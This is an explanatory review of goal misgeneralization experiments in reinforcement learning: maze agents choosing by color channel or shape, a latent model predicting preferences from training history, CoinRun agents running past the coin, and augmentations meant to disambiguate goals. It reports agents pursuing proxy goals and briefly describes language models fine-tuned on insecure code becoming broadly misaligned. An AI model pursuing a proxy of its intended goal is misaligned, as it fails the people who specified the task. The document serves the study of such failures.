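The yellow gem scores 255(*a* + *b*) and the green line scores 255*b*. If *a* is not negative, an agent that used only color could be indifferent between them but could not prefer the line. The obvious explanation for agents that did prefer the line is that they used shape, because in the green grid a green line looks exactly like the yellow line from training and a gem does not. Another possibility is that *a* was negative for some agents, meaning they had learned to count red against an object, perhaps because it helped them tell the target from the walls.

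If shape is the explanation, the channel determines which objects an agent can find, and shape helps determine which of them it goes to. Many of these agents may then have preferred lines and gone to the gem only when they could not detect the line's color.

### Changing the floor

The channel explanation applies equally to red and green, so a red line and a green line should have divided the agents in similar ways, but they did not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the floor textures caused the difference, because their colors are unevenly spread over the three channels. If the textures made a yellow line easier to pick out in the green channel than in the red one, most agents would have learned to use green. They would then have missed the red line and gone to the gem, which is what most agents did.

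To test this, the researchers trained and tested 100 new agents on a plain black floor. The results for red and green lines became much more alike. In another 100 agents trained on a yellow line with a gray floor, the difference also disappeared, although the agents lost more of their competence. Changing the background, which has nothing to do with the reward, therefore altered which objects agents pursued in the test, as expected if agents learn the most available cue. Because the floor changed in the test mazes too, part of the effect may come from how visible the objects were there rather than from what the agents had learned.

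The researchers then gave the black-floor agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels. Agents that preferred red lost some competence, unlike those that preferred green, perhaps because of the colors of the walls or of the mouse that represents the agent.

### How well the channel predicts the choice

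If the explanation is right, the agents that choose a green line over a red one should be the same ones that choose a yellow gem over a red line, because in both cases they are using the green channel and missing the red object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the 100 black-floor agents and found an R² of 0.56. The first preference therefore accounts for 56% of the variation between agents in the second, a correlation of about 0.75.

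The relationship is strong, though weaker than the researchers expected. Measurement error can't explain much of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 test mazes per agent, the standard error of each preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. Both tests also contain a red line, so an unusual reaction to red would affect both of an agent's scores and could produce some of the correlation. A more direct test would blank out one channel of a trained agent's input and check whether the agent can still find the yellow line.

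Some agents clearly don't behave like pure green-channel detectors. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. A pure green-channel detector would have missed the red line and gone to the gem. Agent-8894 apparently detected all three objects and gave more weight to shape than to color. It had learned the goal that Langosco and colleagues' designer might have wanted, though the same kind of training led other agents to pursue the gem.

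In a further experiment, the researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black floor and got a result they could not explain. Red occupies only one channel, so the agents had no choice of channel to make, and the researchers expected no goal misgeneralization. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two. The yellow line is identical to the training target in the red channel, so agents that looked only at that channel should have had no reason to go to the gem.

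In other tests, the same agents had a choice between a red line and a green or blue one. Some reached the red line first in more than 80% of episodes, so they seem to have been avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents may have mistaken it for a wall. If an agent treats green as a sign of a wall, it might also hesitate before a yellow line, which is as bright in the green grid as a green line. Nobody has tested this, but it would mean that agents learn to avoid some colors as well as to seek others. Such avoidance might also help explain why a blue line, which a simple yellow detector would ignore, made some of the yellow-line agents less competent.

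### White lines and unusual agents

For their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black floor. White has a value of 255 in all three color channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways than with yellow. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair, and looked for agents that behaved differently from the rest.

Unlike the others, two agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on over a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. A third agent did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, but was strongly attracted to purple lines. A fourth had no color preference in any test and was competent in all of them. A fifth agent lost much of its competence whenever a maze contained two white lines.

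The best-known outlier is Agent-439, the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. The researchers based their statement that outliers occur on a scale of one in 500 on this agent. That rate is very uncertain, because a single case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 20,000 to one in 90, and because the researchers picked out this behavior after searching through 22 measurements of every agent. The agent was tested on enough mazes that its preference is unlikely to be a fluke. If the true rate is one in 512, someone who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing one like Agent-439.

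The behavior of the other 511 agents may be more informative about color and shape. A white gem and a yellow line pose the same conflict as the original test, since the gem matches the training target in color and the line matches it in shape. Almost all the agents preferred a white line to a yellow one, so they could tell the two colors apart. An agent that followed color above all should therefore have gone to the gem, yet only one competent agent strongly favored it. A general preference for color over shape can't easily explain this result, but the color channels can help explain it. A yellow line keeps two of the three channels of a white one and remains easy to find, while a red line keeps only one of the two channels of a yellow one.

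### Seeds and learned goals

Agents trained with the same reward, network design and kind of maze ended up pursuing different objects. D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation when they retrained image and language models with new seeds, and the maze result extends their finding to learned goals. But Scimeca and colleagues' image networks almost all relied on color, whatever their seed. This may be because color was far easier to learn than the other cues in their pictures, whereas a yellow line is nearly as easy to find through the red channel as through the green. When two cues are about equally available, small differences in the starting weights may decide which one an agent uses.

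An individual agent may also have more than one goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied agents whose training in a simple environment left the goal underspecified. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues at a given moment. If so, a maze agent that goes to the gem half the time might reliably go to the gem in some layouts and to the line in others, rather than being indifferent between them. An average over 1,000 mazes would hide this pattern.

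These results make it risky to draw conclusions from one agent. Brown and Young found that their maze agents tended to favor shape over color, but they trained each agent with only one seed, which they list as a limitation. Their many related agents partly make up for this.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether large models might also contain rare outliers, and note that nobody could afford to retrain a frontier model hundreds of times to find out. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide some evidence from fewer runs in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They trained 12 open language models to write insecure code, using two seeds per model, and checked whether this made them harmful in unrelated situations. Two models became broadly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Some of this disagreement is a matter of degree. With one seed, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points lower on a ten-point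 alignment scale than a version trained on secure code. With the other, it scored 2.06 points lower, and only this larger drop was statistically significant. In the mazes, by contrast, the seed sometimes changed which object the agent pursued.

### What remains of the color preference

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that part of the agents' apparent preference for color comes from how the image encodes color, and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. Their evidence is good. Changing the line from red to green changed many agents' choices, changing the floor changed the pattern again, and the agents' preference between red and green lines predicted much of their preference between the gem and the line.

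The word "arbitrary" fits the black-floor agents best, since they split about evenly between red and green. On textured floors, most agents avoided the red line. The background seems to have favored one color channel, so a designer who knew the textures might have predicted this result. The evidence that shape had no influence is weaker. Some agents chose a green line over a yellow gem, and the white-line agents did not rush to a white gem. Both behaviors are hard to explain unless shape also influenced these agents.

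These results do not show that agents in general lack a real preference for color. The researchers acknowledge that their simplified maze may not be varied enough for an agent to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect more complex vision-based agents to show a preference between color and shape even if the maze agents did not. They also note that real images rarely contain pure one- or two-channel colors. A red school bus in a photograph has some green and blue in it, so a driving system that relied on the green channel would still detect the bus, though it would appear darker than usual.

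## 298 maze agents trained on one or two goals in sequence

The yellow-line agents usually went to the object of the right color, partly because of how the picture encoded yellow. Brown and Young also trained agents to find colored shapes in mazes, but shape usually outweighed color there. They trained 298 agents, some on one goal and some on two goals one after the other, so they could also see how an earlier goal affects what an agent pursues later. They then built a small mathematical model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history.

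### Colored shapes in a small maze

Each maze is an 8 by 8 grid, and each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The walls are black and a gray circle marks the agent. The agent receives a 128 by 128 pixel image, so each square is 16 pixels wide, compared with two or three in the largest yellow-line mazes. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the target and loses 0.1 for every other step. An episode ends when the agent reaches the target or after 200 steps.

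The target is a diagonal cross, plus sign, diamond or ring, colored black, red or blue. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of these 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects, which in some cases was the agent's original object. This produced 96 two-stage agents. They left out blue second goals because blue, like red, occupies a single color channel and should give mirror-image results. Training for the other 190 agents included distractors, objects that looked like possible targets but earned no reward.

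The tests used 24 objects, which came in the training colors plus green and in the training shapes plus a filled circle and a hollow diamond. For each of the 276 possible pairs, every agent ran through 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

### Turning choices into scores

Training gave an agent no reason to choose consistently between, say, a green ring and a black plus. To find out whether its choices followed any order, Brown and Young used the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players. Each object gets a score *V*, and the agent should choose object A over object B with probability

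$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a 76% win rate, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. The researchers treat "neither" as another competitor. If an agent reaches A in 60 mazes, B in 30 and neither in 10, then A beats B 67% of the time, A beats "neither" 86% and B beats "neither" 75%. They set the score of "neither" to zero, so a negative score means an agent tends to run out of time instead of reaching the object.

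This method uses 24 scores to describe an agent's choices across 276 pairs of objects. The scores cannot fit an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to pluses and pluses to crosses. The researchers fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Guessing would be right in 50%, so the agents ranked even unfamiliar objects fairly consistently.

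Consistency doesn't show what the ranking depends on, because an agent that headed for whatever was brightest in one color channel would also be consistent. The agents gave most objects negative scores, so in many tests they either ignored both objects or could not find them. Agents whose training goals covered more colors and shapes pursued more of the test objects.

### What the agents preferred

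The researchers compared colors with shapes by averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as all red objects or all rings. In agents trained on a single goal, the target's shape usually influenced later choices more than its color did. The cross had the strongest influence and black had the weakest.

The maze walls are black, so black was a poor cue for finding the target even during training, and agents trained on black targets learned to go by shape instead. Four of the 12 single-goal agents had black targets, which pushes any average over colors toward a shape preference.

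Even agents with red targets did not all prefer shape to color. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both had the same network design, target color and amount of training.

Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a cross of another color. Afterward it still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, and it also preferred crosses. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in comparable agents never trained on it. This is easy to understand for agents trained without distractors, because nothing in their second stage had that feature, so they had no reason to stop seeking it.

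When the two goals shared a feature, the first goal interfered with learning about the second. After learning to reach another red object, an agent trained on a red cross came to prefer red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The training curves suggest this happened because some agents could succeed from the start without learning the new shape. An agent's reward usually dropped when its goal changed and then recovered, but in some cases it did not drop, because the new target had a feature the agent was already seeking.

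Training order mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents valued crosses much more if they were trained on the cross first. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Blocking and overshadowing

Psychologists have seen this kind of interference in animals. *Classical Conditioning* describes an experiment in which an animal repeatedly receives an electric shock after a signal such as a light, until it responds to the light. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, followed by the shock. The sound now predicts the shock perfectly, but the animal does not respond to the sound alone. Leon Kamin first demonstrated this effect, called blocking, in rats. Animals do learn about the added cue if the experimenter changes the outcome, for example by making a reward larger (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine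 prediction errors*). This suggests that learning depends on surprise.

In overshadowing, by contrast, the animal encounters both cues together from the beginning, and the more noticeable one gains most of the influence over its behavior.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports a similar effect in an experiment where neural networks had to compute four features. Each additional simple feature reduced the share of the network's internal activity devoted to the others.

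The Rescorla-Wagner model of animal learning explains both effects with one rule. In the notation of Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, the rule is

$$w_{n+1}=w_n+\alpha\,x_n\,(r_n-v_n),\qquad v_n=w_n\cdot x_n$$

Here $x_n$ lists the cues present on trial *n*, $w_n$ holds the strength of each cue, $r_n$ is the reward, $v_n$ is the reward the animal expects and α is the learning rate. Suppose the reward is 1 and the light has reached a strength of 1. When the sound is added, the animal already expects a reward of 1, so the error is zero and the sound's strength stays at 0. If both cues start at zero and are equally noticeable, each ends up at 0.5. If the light's strength grows three times as fast, the light ends up at 0.75 and the sound at 0.25.

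A weak cue can therefore block a stronger one by coming first. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the hypothetical example of a squirrel that learns to find fruit by a tree's shape in a season when the tree has no odor, and later ignores the odor even though it is more noticeable than the shape. Similarly, an early preference for red limited what maze agents learned about the cross, the strongest feature. Blocking need not be complete, though. In the simulations of *PALMS* (2026), making the new cue more noticeable reduced blocking.

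Researchers dispute how reliably blocking occurs in animals. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* describes 15 failed attempts by Maes and colleagues to reproduce it, and the reply that newer theories predict little blocking between cues perceived through the same sense. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes the failures to the experiments' methods, including the choice of cues and the use of a single control procedure. This dispute doesn't affect the maze result, because Brown and Young measured the interference directly in the agents. But color and shape are both visual cues, so the agents may differ from animals in the details.

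### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's "latent policy gradients" model replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, the latent variables *w*, and simulates how training would change them.

The model describes an object *x* as a list of ten zeros and ones, one for each of the four colors and six shapes. A red cross has a one for "red" and a one for "cross". The object's value is

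$$V(x)=x\cdot Sw$$

where *S* is a 10-by-10 table of numbers, the same for every agent. Because this formula is linear, the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of a cross. With objects *a* and *b* in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching *a* first is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{V(a)}}{e^{V(a)}+e^{V(b)}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither.

During training without a distractor, the only object is the goal *g*, and the agent reaches it with probability $P=1/(1+e^{-V(g)})$. The simulated training adjusts *w* to increase

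$$J=P+\tau\,h(P),\qquad h(P)=-P\ln P-(1-P)\ln(1-P)$$

The entropy *h* is largest when *P* is one half, so this term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The constant τ sets the strength of this effect.

A policy gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy increases the objective fastest. To find it here, differentiate in three steps. The derivative of *J* with respect to *P* is $1+\tau\ln\frac{1-P}{P}$, which equals $1-\tau V(g)$. The derivative of *P* with respect to *V*(*g*) is *P*(1 − *P*), and the derivative of *V*(*g*) with respect to *w* is $S^Tg$. Multiplying them gives

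$$\nabla J=(1-\tau V(g))\,P(1-P)\,S^Tg$$

Every update therefore moves *w* along the same line, in the direction $S^Tg$, and the updates stop once *V*(*g*) reaches 1/τ. If $V_{\text{old}}(g)$ is the goal's value before training, the result is

$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}+\frac{1/\tau-V_{\text{old}}(g)}{|S^Tg|^2}\,S^Tg$$

The settings of *w* that give the goal a value of exactly 1/τ form a hyperplane, a flat surface in the ten-dimensional space. Training projects *w* onto this hyperplane, moving *w* to the nearest point on it. A second stage of training projects the result onto the hyperplane for the second goal.

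The numerator in the last formula plays the same role as the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner model. If the agent already values the new goal because of a shared feature, the numerator is small and the agent learns little about the goal's other feature. Old preferences persist because moving to the nearest point on the surface changes them only as much as needed to make the new goal valuable enough.

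### A red cross and a red diamond

If all the latent variables start at zero, the value of any object *x* after training on *g* is

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{x\cdot SS^Tg}{|S^Tg|^2}$$

The table $SS^T$ shows how training on one feature changes the value of another. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature drives learning. Brown and Young fitted it to all 298 agents, and these are the entries needed for two examples:

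| | Blue | Red | Cross | Diamond | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | −0.477 | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 | 0.449 |
| Cross | −0.125 | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 | −1.456 |
| Diamond | 0.250 | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 | −1.178 |

The fitted τ is 0.698, so a training goal ends up with a value of 1.43, which corresponds to the agent reaching it 81% of the time.

An agent trained on a red cross is offered a blue cross and a red ring. For the red cross, $|S^Tg|^2$ is 4.516 + 8.882 − 2(0.414) = 12.570. For the blue cross, the four entries that link blue and cross with red and cross sum to −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866. Dividing this by 12.570 and then by 0.698 gives a value of 0.90. The same calculation for the red ring gives 3.095 and a value of 0.35. The blue cross, which matches the trained goal in shape, has the higher value, and the agent should reach it first about 50%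 of the time, the red ring first 29% and neither 21%.

For an agent trained on a red diamond, $|S^Tg|^2$ is 8.720. A blue diamond has a value of 0.60 and a red ring 0.68, so color matters slightly more than shape. The predicted rates are 38% and 41%, respectively.

Starting from zero is a simplification, because the fitted model starts every latent variable at −0.372, which gives each object a negative value before training. With that start, the blue cross beats the red ring by more (0.57 to −1.34), but the second result reverses, and the blue diamond beats the red ring (−0.24 to −0.52). A red plus beats the blue diamond from either start, by 1.04 to 0.60 from zero and by 0.49 to −0.24 from −0.372. Under the formula, then, color and shape are nearly equal for this agent, and the outcome depends on the particular objects. The actual red-diamond agent strongly preferred red things, which is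 better evidence that color can win.

Describing the result as a general "shape bias" obscures these differences between shapes. On the diagonal of the fitted table, the cross has a strength of 8.9, the ring and plus 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5, and black 1.6. Because red is stronger than the diamond, someone who knew only that agents usually favor shape over color would make the wrong prediction about the red-diamond agent.

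"Shape" may also not mean the same thing for these agents as it does for people. Training on a filled diamond barely changes the value of a hollow diamond (−0.003), but it raises the value of a filled circle (1.277). The agents seem to have learned something closer to a pattern of filled pixels than an outline. This might also explain why the diamond is weak, since it resembles the gray circle that marks the agent in every picture, but nobody has tested this.

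### Blocking in numbers

The same table shows how the model produces blocking. These are the values of single features after different training, with every latent variable starting at zero:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

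After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, so its value has to rise by only 0.83 to reach 1.43. The cross shape therefore ends up at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The diamond shape keeps most of its value, although it no longer brings any reward. Reversing the training order more than doubles the cross shape's final value. A starting value of −0.372 makes the blocking even stronger.

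Distractors work differently because they can reduce a feature's value. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring. When all values are zero, the agent is equally likely to reach the goal, the distractor or neither, and the first update adds two thirds of the goal's direction and subtracts one third of the distractor's. The value of "red" therefore rises half as much as the value of "cross", and the value of "ring" falls. A designer who wants an agent to use shape could therefore train it in mazes with distractors that have the goal's color but a different shape.

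### How well the model predicts

Brown and Young measured the distance between predicted and observed choices with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. They compared their model with several alternatives. For the last column, they fitted each model only to agents with one training stage, then used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

| Model | All agents | Held-out agents | Two-stage agents, from one-stage fit |
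| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Adds combinations of features, no cross-effects | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 |
| No cross-effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model that adds separate values for color and shape could score no lower than 0.125 across all agents, even with its own ten values for each agent. The full model covers 89% of the distance between predicting equal chances and that limit, with 57 fitted numbers instead of 2,980. It predicted the effect of distractors almost as well when fitted only to agents trained without them.

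Using only the last training stage makes the predictions much worse, which confirms that earlier goals matter. Ignoring the order of the goals barely changes the results in the first two columns. Order can change an individual agent's preferences, but it explains little of the variation across all agents, and the researchers suspect that their model doesn't yet fully capture its effects.

The assumption that color and shape values add up is also imperfect. A model with a separate value for each of the 24 objects could reach 0.092, so some agents must value particular combinations of color and shape. The model with combinations of features did worse than the full model, but the researchers had removed its cross-effects to limit the number of parameters. It did better than the other model without cross-effects (0.161 against 0.177). The researchers did not report a model with both feature combinations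 and cross-effects.

The model correctly predicts which object an agent prefers in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% in a count that leaves out mazes where the agent reached neither object. Leaving out those mazes can't change which object is ahead, so the difference probably comes from pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object and a few episodes decided which one was ahead.

### Is this a bias of convolutional networks?

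Brown and Young attribute their agents' preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, but the two studies they cite don't support such a general claim. Ritter and colleagues tested networks that had already learned ImageNet's labels, which probably reward attention to shape. Feinman and Lake's untrained convolutional network slightly favored color and needed fewer images to learn a color bias than a shape bias.

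Other convolutional networks favored color when both cues were equally informative. Scimeca and colleagues' ResNet20 relied mostly on color, and the yellow-line agents usually went to the yellow gem. Since convolutional networks can develop either preference, the architecture alone can't explain why Brown and Young's agents favored shape.

A more likely explanation is that their mazes made shape unusually easy to extract. The objects were large enough to recognize and always appeared upright and in the same position within a square. The network's first layer moves an 8-by-8-pixel filter across the picture in steps of 4 pixels. Since the squares are 16 pixels wide, a cross lines up with the filter the same way in every square, and the network can recognize it from a fixed pattern of pixels. In the larger yellow-line mazes, the target was a few colored pixels or had vanished. The objects in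 Hill and colleagues' room rotated, and that agent also tended to choose by color.

Color channels could also create a false preference for shape. On a white floor, red and blue objects look equally dark in the green channel, so an agent that used only that channel would confuse the colors and choose by shape. But in the fitted model, training on red slightly lowered the value of blue, which suggests that most agents could tell the two colors apart.

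The experiment gives weaker evidence about the role of chance. The 96 two-stage agents trained without distractors started as copies of 12 first-stage agents, so a quirk in one first-stage run could reappear in eight of them. This makes the good predictions for held-out agents less impressive, because many of those agents share a first stage with agents used to fit the model. Each agent was trained with only one seed, so the experiment also can't show how often a red-diamond agent trained with a different seed would favor red.

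All the agents used the same algorithm and network design in the same kind of maze. Repeating the experiment with another architecture would test the researchers' explanation directly. Keeping the architecture but shrinking or rotating the objects would test the alternative explanation, which predicts that more agents would then follow color.

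## The coin at the end of the level and the effect of more varied training

In the mazes with colored lines and crosses, the target could appear anywhere, so an agent could recognize it only by its appearance. If the target always appears in the same place, the agent can learn to go to that place, whatever is there. The best-known example is the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns 10 points, the only points available. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random reachable spots, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

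### Coin, wall or right

Going to the coin, going to the wall and going right all earned the same reward in training. The researchers made the end wall permeable to tell the last two apart. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it ran through it and kept going right.

The training algorithm uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic had learned something different from the actor. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just left of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

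The coin may still have slightly influenced the agent. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often than that. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible. These agents probably collected most of their coins by chance.

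### Moving the coin in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin at a random spot in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and moving it in more levels helped further. In the 2% case, an agent that ignored the coin would have lost at most 2% of its training reward, because it would still have collected every coin at the end of a level. That small loss was enough to change what the agents learned to seek. But 2% of the usual 100,000 training levels is still about 2,000, so the agents had many chances to learn from the moved coins.

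Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of every training level. The resulting agent went to coins anywhere in a level. It had never encountered a coin in the left or middle part during training, so it must have learned something about the coin itself.

It was harder to train agents not to rely on position in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Larger regions helped, but agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which surprised the researchers.

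The results may differ because following the proxy hurts performance less in the maze. An agent that heads for the corner ends up near the cheese and needs only a short search to find it. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps over the coin and runs to the end gets no reward unless it turns back. The researchers did not test this explanation.

### Why recoloring leaves the coin ambiguous

Moving the coin requires control over how the game builds its levels. Recoloring the picture is much easier and helps agents cope better with new scenery, but it can't separate "get the coin" from "go right". Running right still leads to the coin and its 10 points in every recolored level. Both goals produce the same moves, so training on more recolored levels gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

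In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) developed a method that is a good test of this argument because it changes appearance drastically. They put an extra convolutional layer with random weights in front of the agent's network, so each pixel's new color is a random mixture of the colors around it. They drew new weights at every step of training and left the picture unaltered 10% of the time. They also penalized the network for responding differently to the original and altered versions of a picture.

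The researchers trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels that used half of the game's visual themes, then tested them on 1,000 levels with the other half. Their agents collected the coin in 58.7% of the test levels. Agents trained with cutout, which covers parts of the picture with colored boxes, collected it in 39.8%. In a 3D maze, an agent trained with a single style of walls and floors scored 358 points in unfamiliar styles, while an ordinary agent trained with 16 styles scored 218.

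The coin was at the right-hand end of both the training and the test levels of CoinRun, so an agent that had learned only to go right would have scored as well as one that had learned to get the coin. The rise from 39.8% to 58.7% therefore can't show which goal the agents had learned. Lee and colleagues did not discuss this, since they were studying visual changes and not goals.

When the same method altered a cue, it did change which cue a network used. Lee and colleagues trained an image classifier on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network classified 40.3% of the test pictures correctly, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often relied on brightness. Adding the random layer raised accuracy to 84.4%. The layer made brightness an unreliable guide to the label, but it did not make the coin's position in CoinRun any less reliable.

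Recoloring might even strengthen the preference for going right. CoinRun shows only the area around the agent, so the coin is probably out of sight for much of a level, and until it appears the agent can only head right. If the coin also looks different each time, it becomes harder to recognize, but the direction stays just as easy to follow. Recoloring would, in Hermann and colleagues' terms, make the coin less available without making "right" any less predictive. Testing this would require training agents with and without the random layer, then moving the coin.

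### Style transfer for agents

Stylized ImageNet made texture useless for labeling photographs, and researchers have tried similar repainting on games. In *Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman and Xue (2022) sorted an agent's game images into three clusters of similar-looking images and trained a generator to repaint images from one cluster in the style of another. The generator mainly changed backgrounds and object textures, leaving the objects in place. The agent learned from the repainted images.

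The researchers tested this method, called Thinker, on four games: Maze, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball and Jumper. After training on 200 levels of each, Thinker's agents did better on new levels than ordinary agents and agents trained with cutout. Using ten clusters instead of three worsened performance in Maze, perhaps because the generator began to alter things that mattered. The researchers also expect the method to struggle when levels differ mainly in structure, such as the layout of a maze, rather than appearance.

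A later method from the same researchers repaints pictures in whatever style most disrupts the agent's choices. In *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman and Xue (2023) train the policy π to minimize

$$L=L_{\text{reward}}+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x),\,\pi(\cdot\mid x')\big]$$

Here *x* is the original picture and *x′* the repainted one. The first term is smaller when the agent earns more reward. The second compares the agent's move probabilities in the two pictures and is zero when those probabilities are identical. Training pushes the generator to increase this second term and the agent to reduce it.

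The method had a higher average test reward than both ordinary training and cutout in only 5 of 16 games. In CoinRun, it scored 7.01, while ordinary training scored 8.53.

Even if the second term worked perfectly, it would not favor an agent that seeks the coin. An agent that seeks the coin by its shape can choose the same moves in both pictures and avoid any penalty, but so can an agent that runs right and jumps over obstacles. In both studies, Rahman and Xue judged the agents by how much reward they earned in new levels. Neither study's main experiments put two candidate goals in conflict, so the scores do not show whether repainting changes what an agent seeks.

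### Which changes rule out which goals

The experiments suggest that an augmentation removes a cue from the candidate goals only if it varies that cue while the reward stays fixed. The table shows how this general rule applies to CoinRun and to the maze with a yellow line.

| Change to the training levels | Goal that stops earning full reward | Goals that still earn full reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
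| Recolor everything in CoinRun | Seek the coin's usual color | Seek the coin's shape; go right |
| Move the coin | Go right | Seek the coin's color; seek its shape |
| Mirror CoinRun and swap the left and right moves | Go right | Seek the coin; go to the far end |
| Recolor the yellow line | Seek yellow | Seek lines; seek any object |
| Change the yellow line's shape | Seek lines | Seek yellow; seek any object |

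Mirroring a level changes the coin's position as well as the level's appearance. If half the levels ran from right to left, an agent that always went right would often fail. But an agent could still learn to run to the far end and ignore the coin, so mirroring would replace one position cue with another.

The rule identifies which goals remain possible. If several do, which one the agent learns still depends on how available their cues are and on chance. Varying a cue only occasionally makes it less predictive without removing it. This was enough in CoinRun when 2% of levels were varied, but not in the corner maze when the cheese moved only a little.

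In a task where color and shape conflict, a designer can use the rule to favor shape. Suppose the line in the maze had a new random color in each episode and always earned 10 points. Looking for yellow would fail in most episodes, so the agent would have to use something else. When later offered a yellow gem and a red line, it should be more likely to choose the line.

This might not be enough, because the line was the only object in the training mazes. An agent could earn every reward by going to anything that wasn't a wall or floor, and would then have no reason to prefer the line to the gem. The designer could prevent this by adding distractors like Brown and Young's, with other shapes but the same random colors.

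Recoloring is a problem if the designer wants the agent to use color. Suppose an agent should collect red fruit, which adds 1 point, and avoid green fruit of the same shape, which subtracts 1 point. If there are equal numbers of each kind, and the designer gives each fruit a random color but keeps its original value, a fruit of either color is as likely to subtract a point as to add one, so the agent can't learn the task from appearance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail in a game where good and bad objects differ only in color.

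They also tried a less extreme version, in which CoinRun agents had to collect gold coins and avoid silver ones. The agents learned the task and did better against new backgrounds than ordinary agents. The researchers' explanation is that the agents could use other information, such as the coins' location, because the level's layout never changed. If so, the augmentation led the agents to rely on position instead of color, the intended cue. Swapping the gold and silver coins after training would be a simple test.

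An agent can still learn some color tasks with the random layer. In a game where keys open doors of the same color, a red key and a red door still match after the layer transforms both, so the agent can learn to compare colors even if it can't rely on any particular one.

### Generating possible rewards and asking a person

Another approach is to have the agent work out what its reward might have meant and then ask. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this in *CoinRun* with an algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They first trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and ACE compared the images from these levels with those from training. It produced two candidate reward functions that both fitted the training rewards, one corresponding to reaching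 the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

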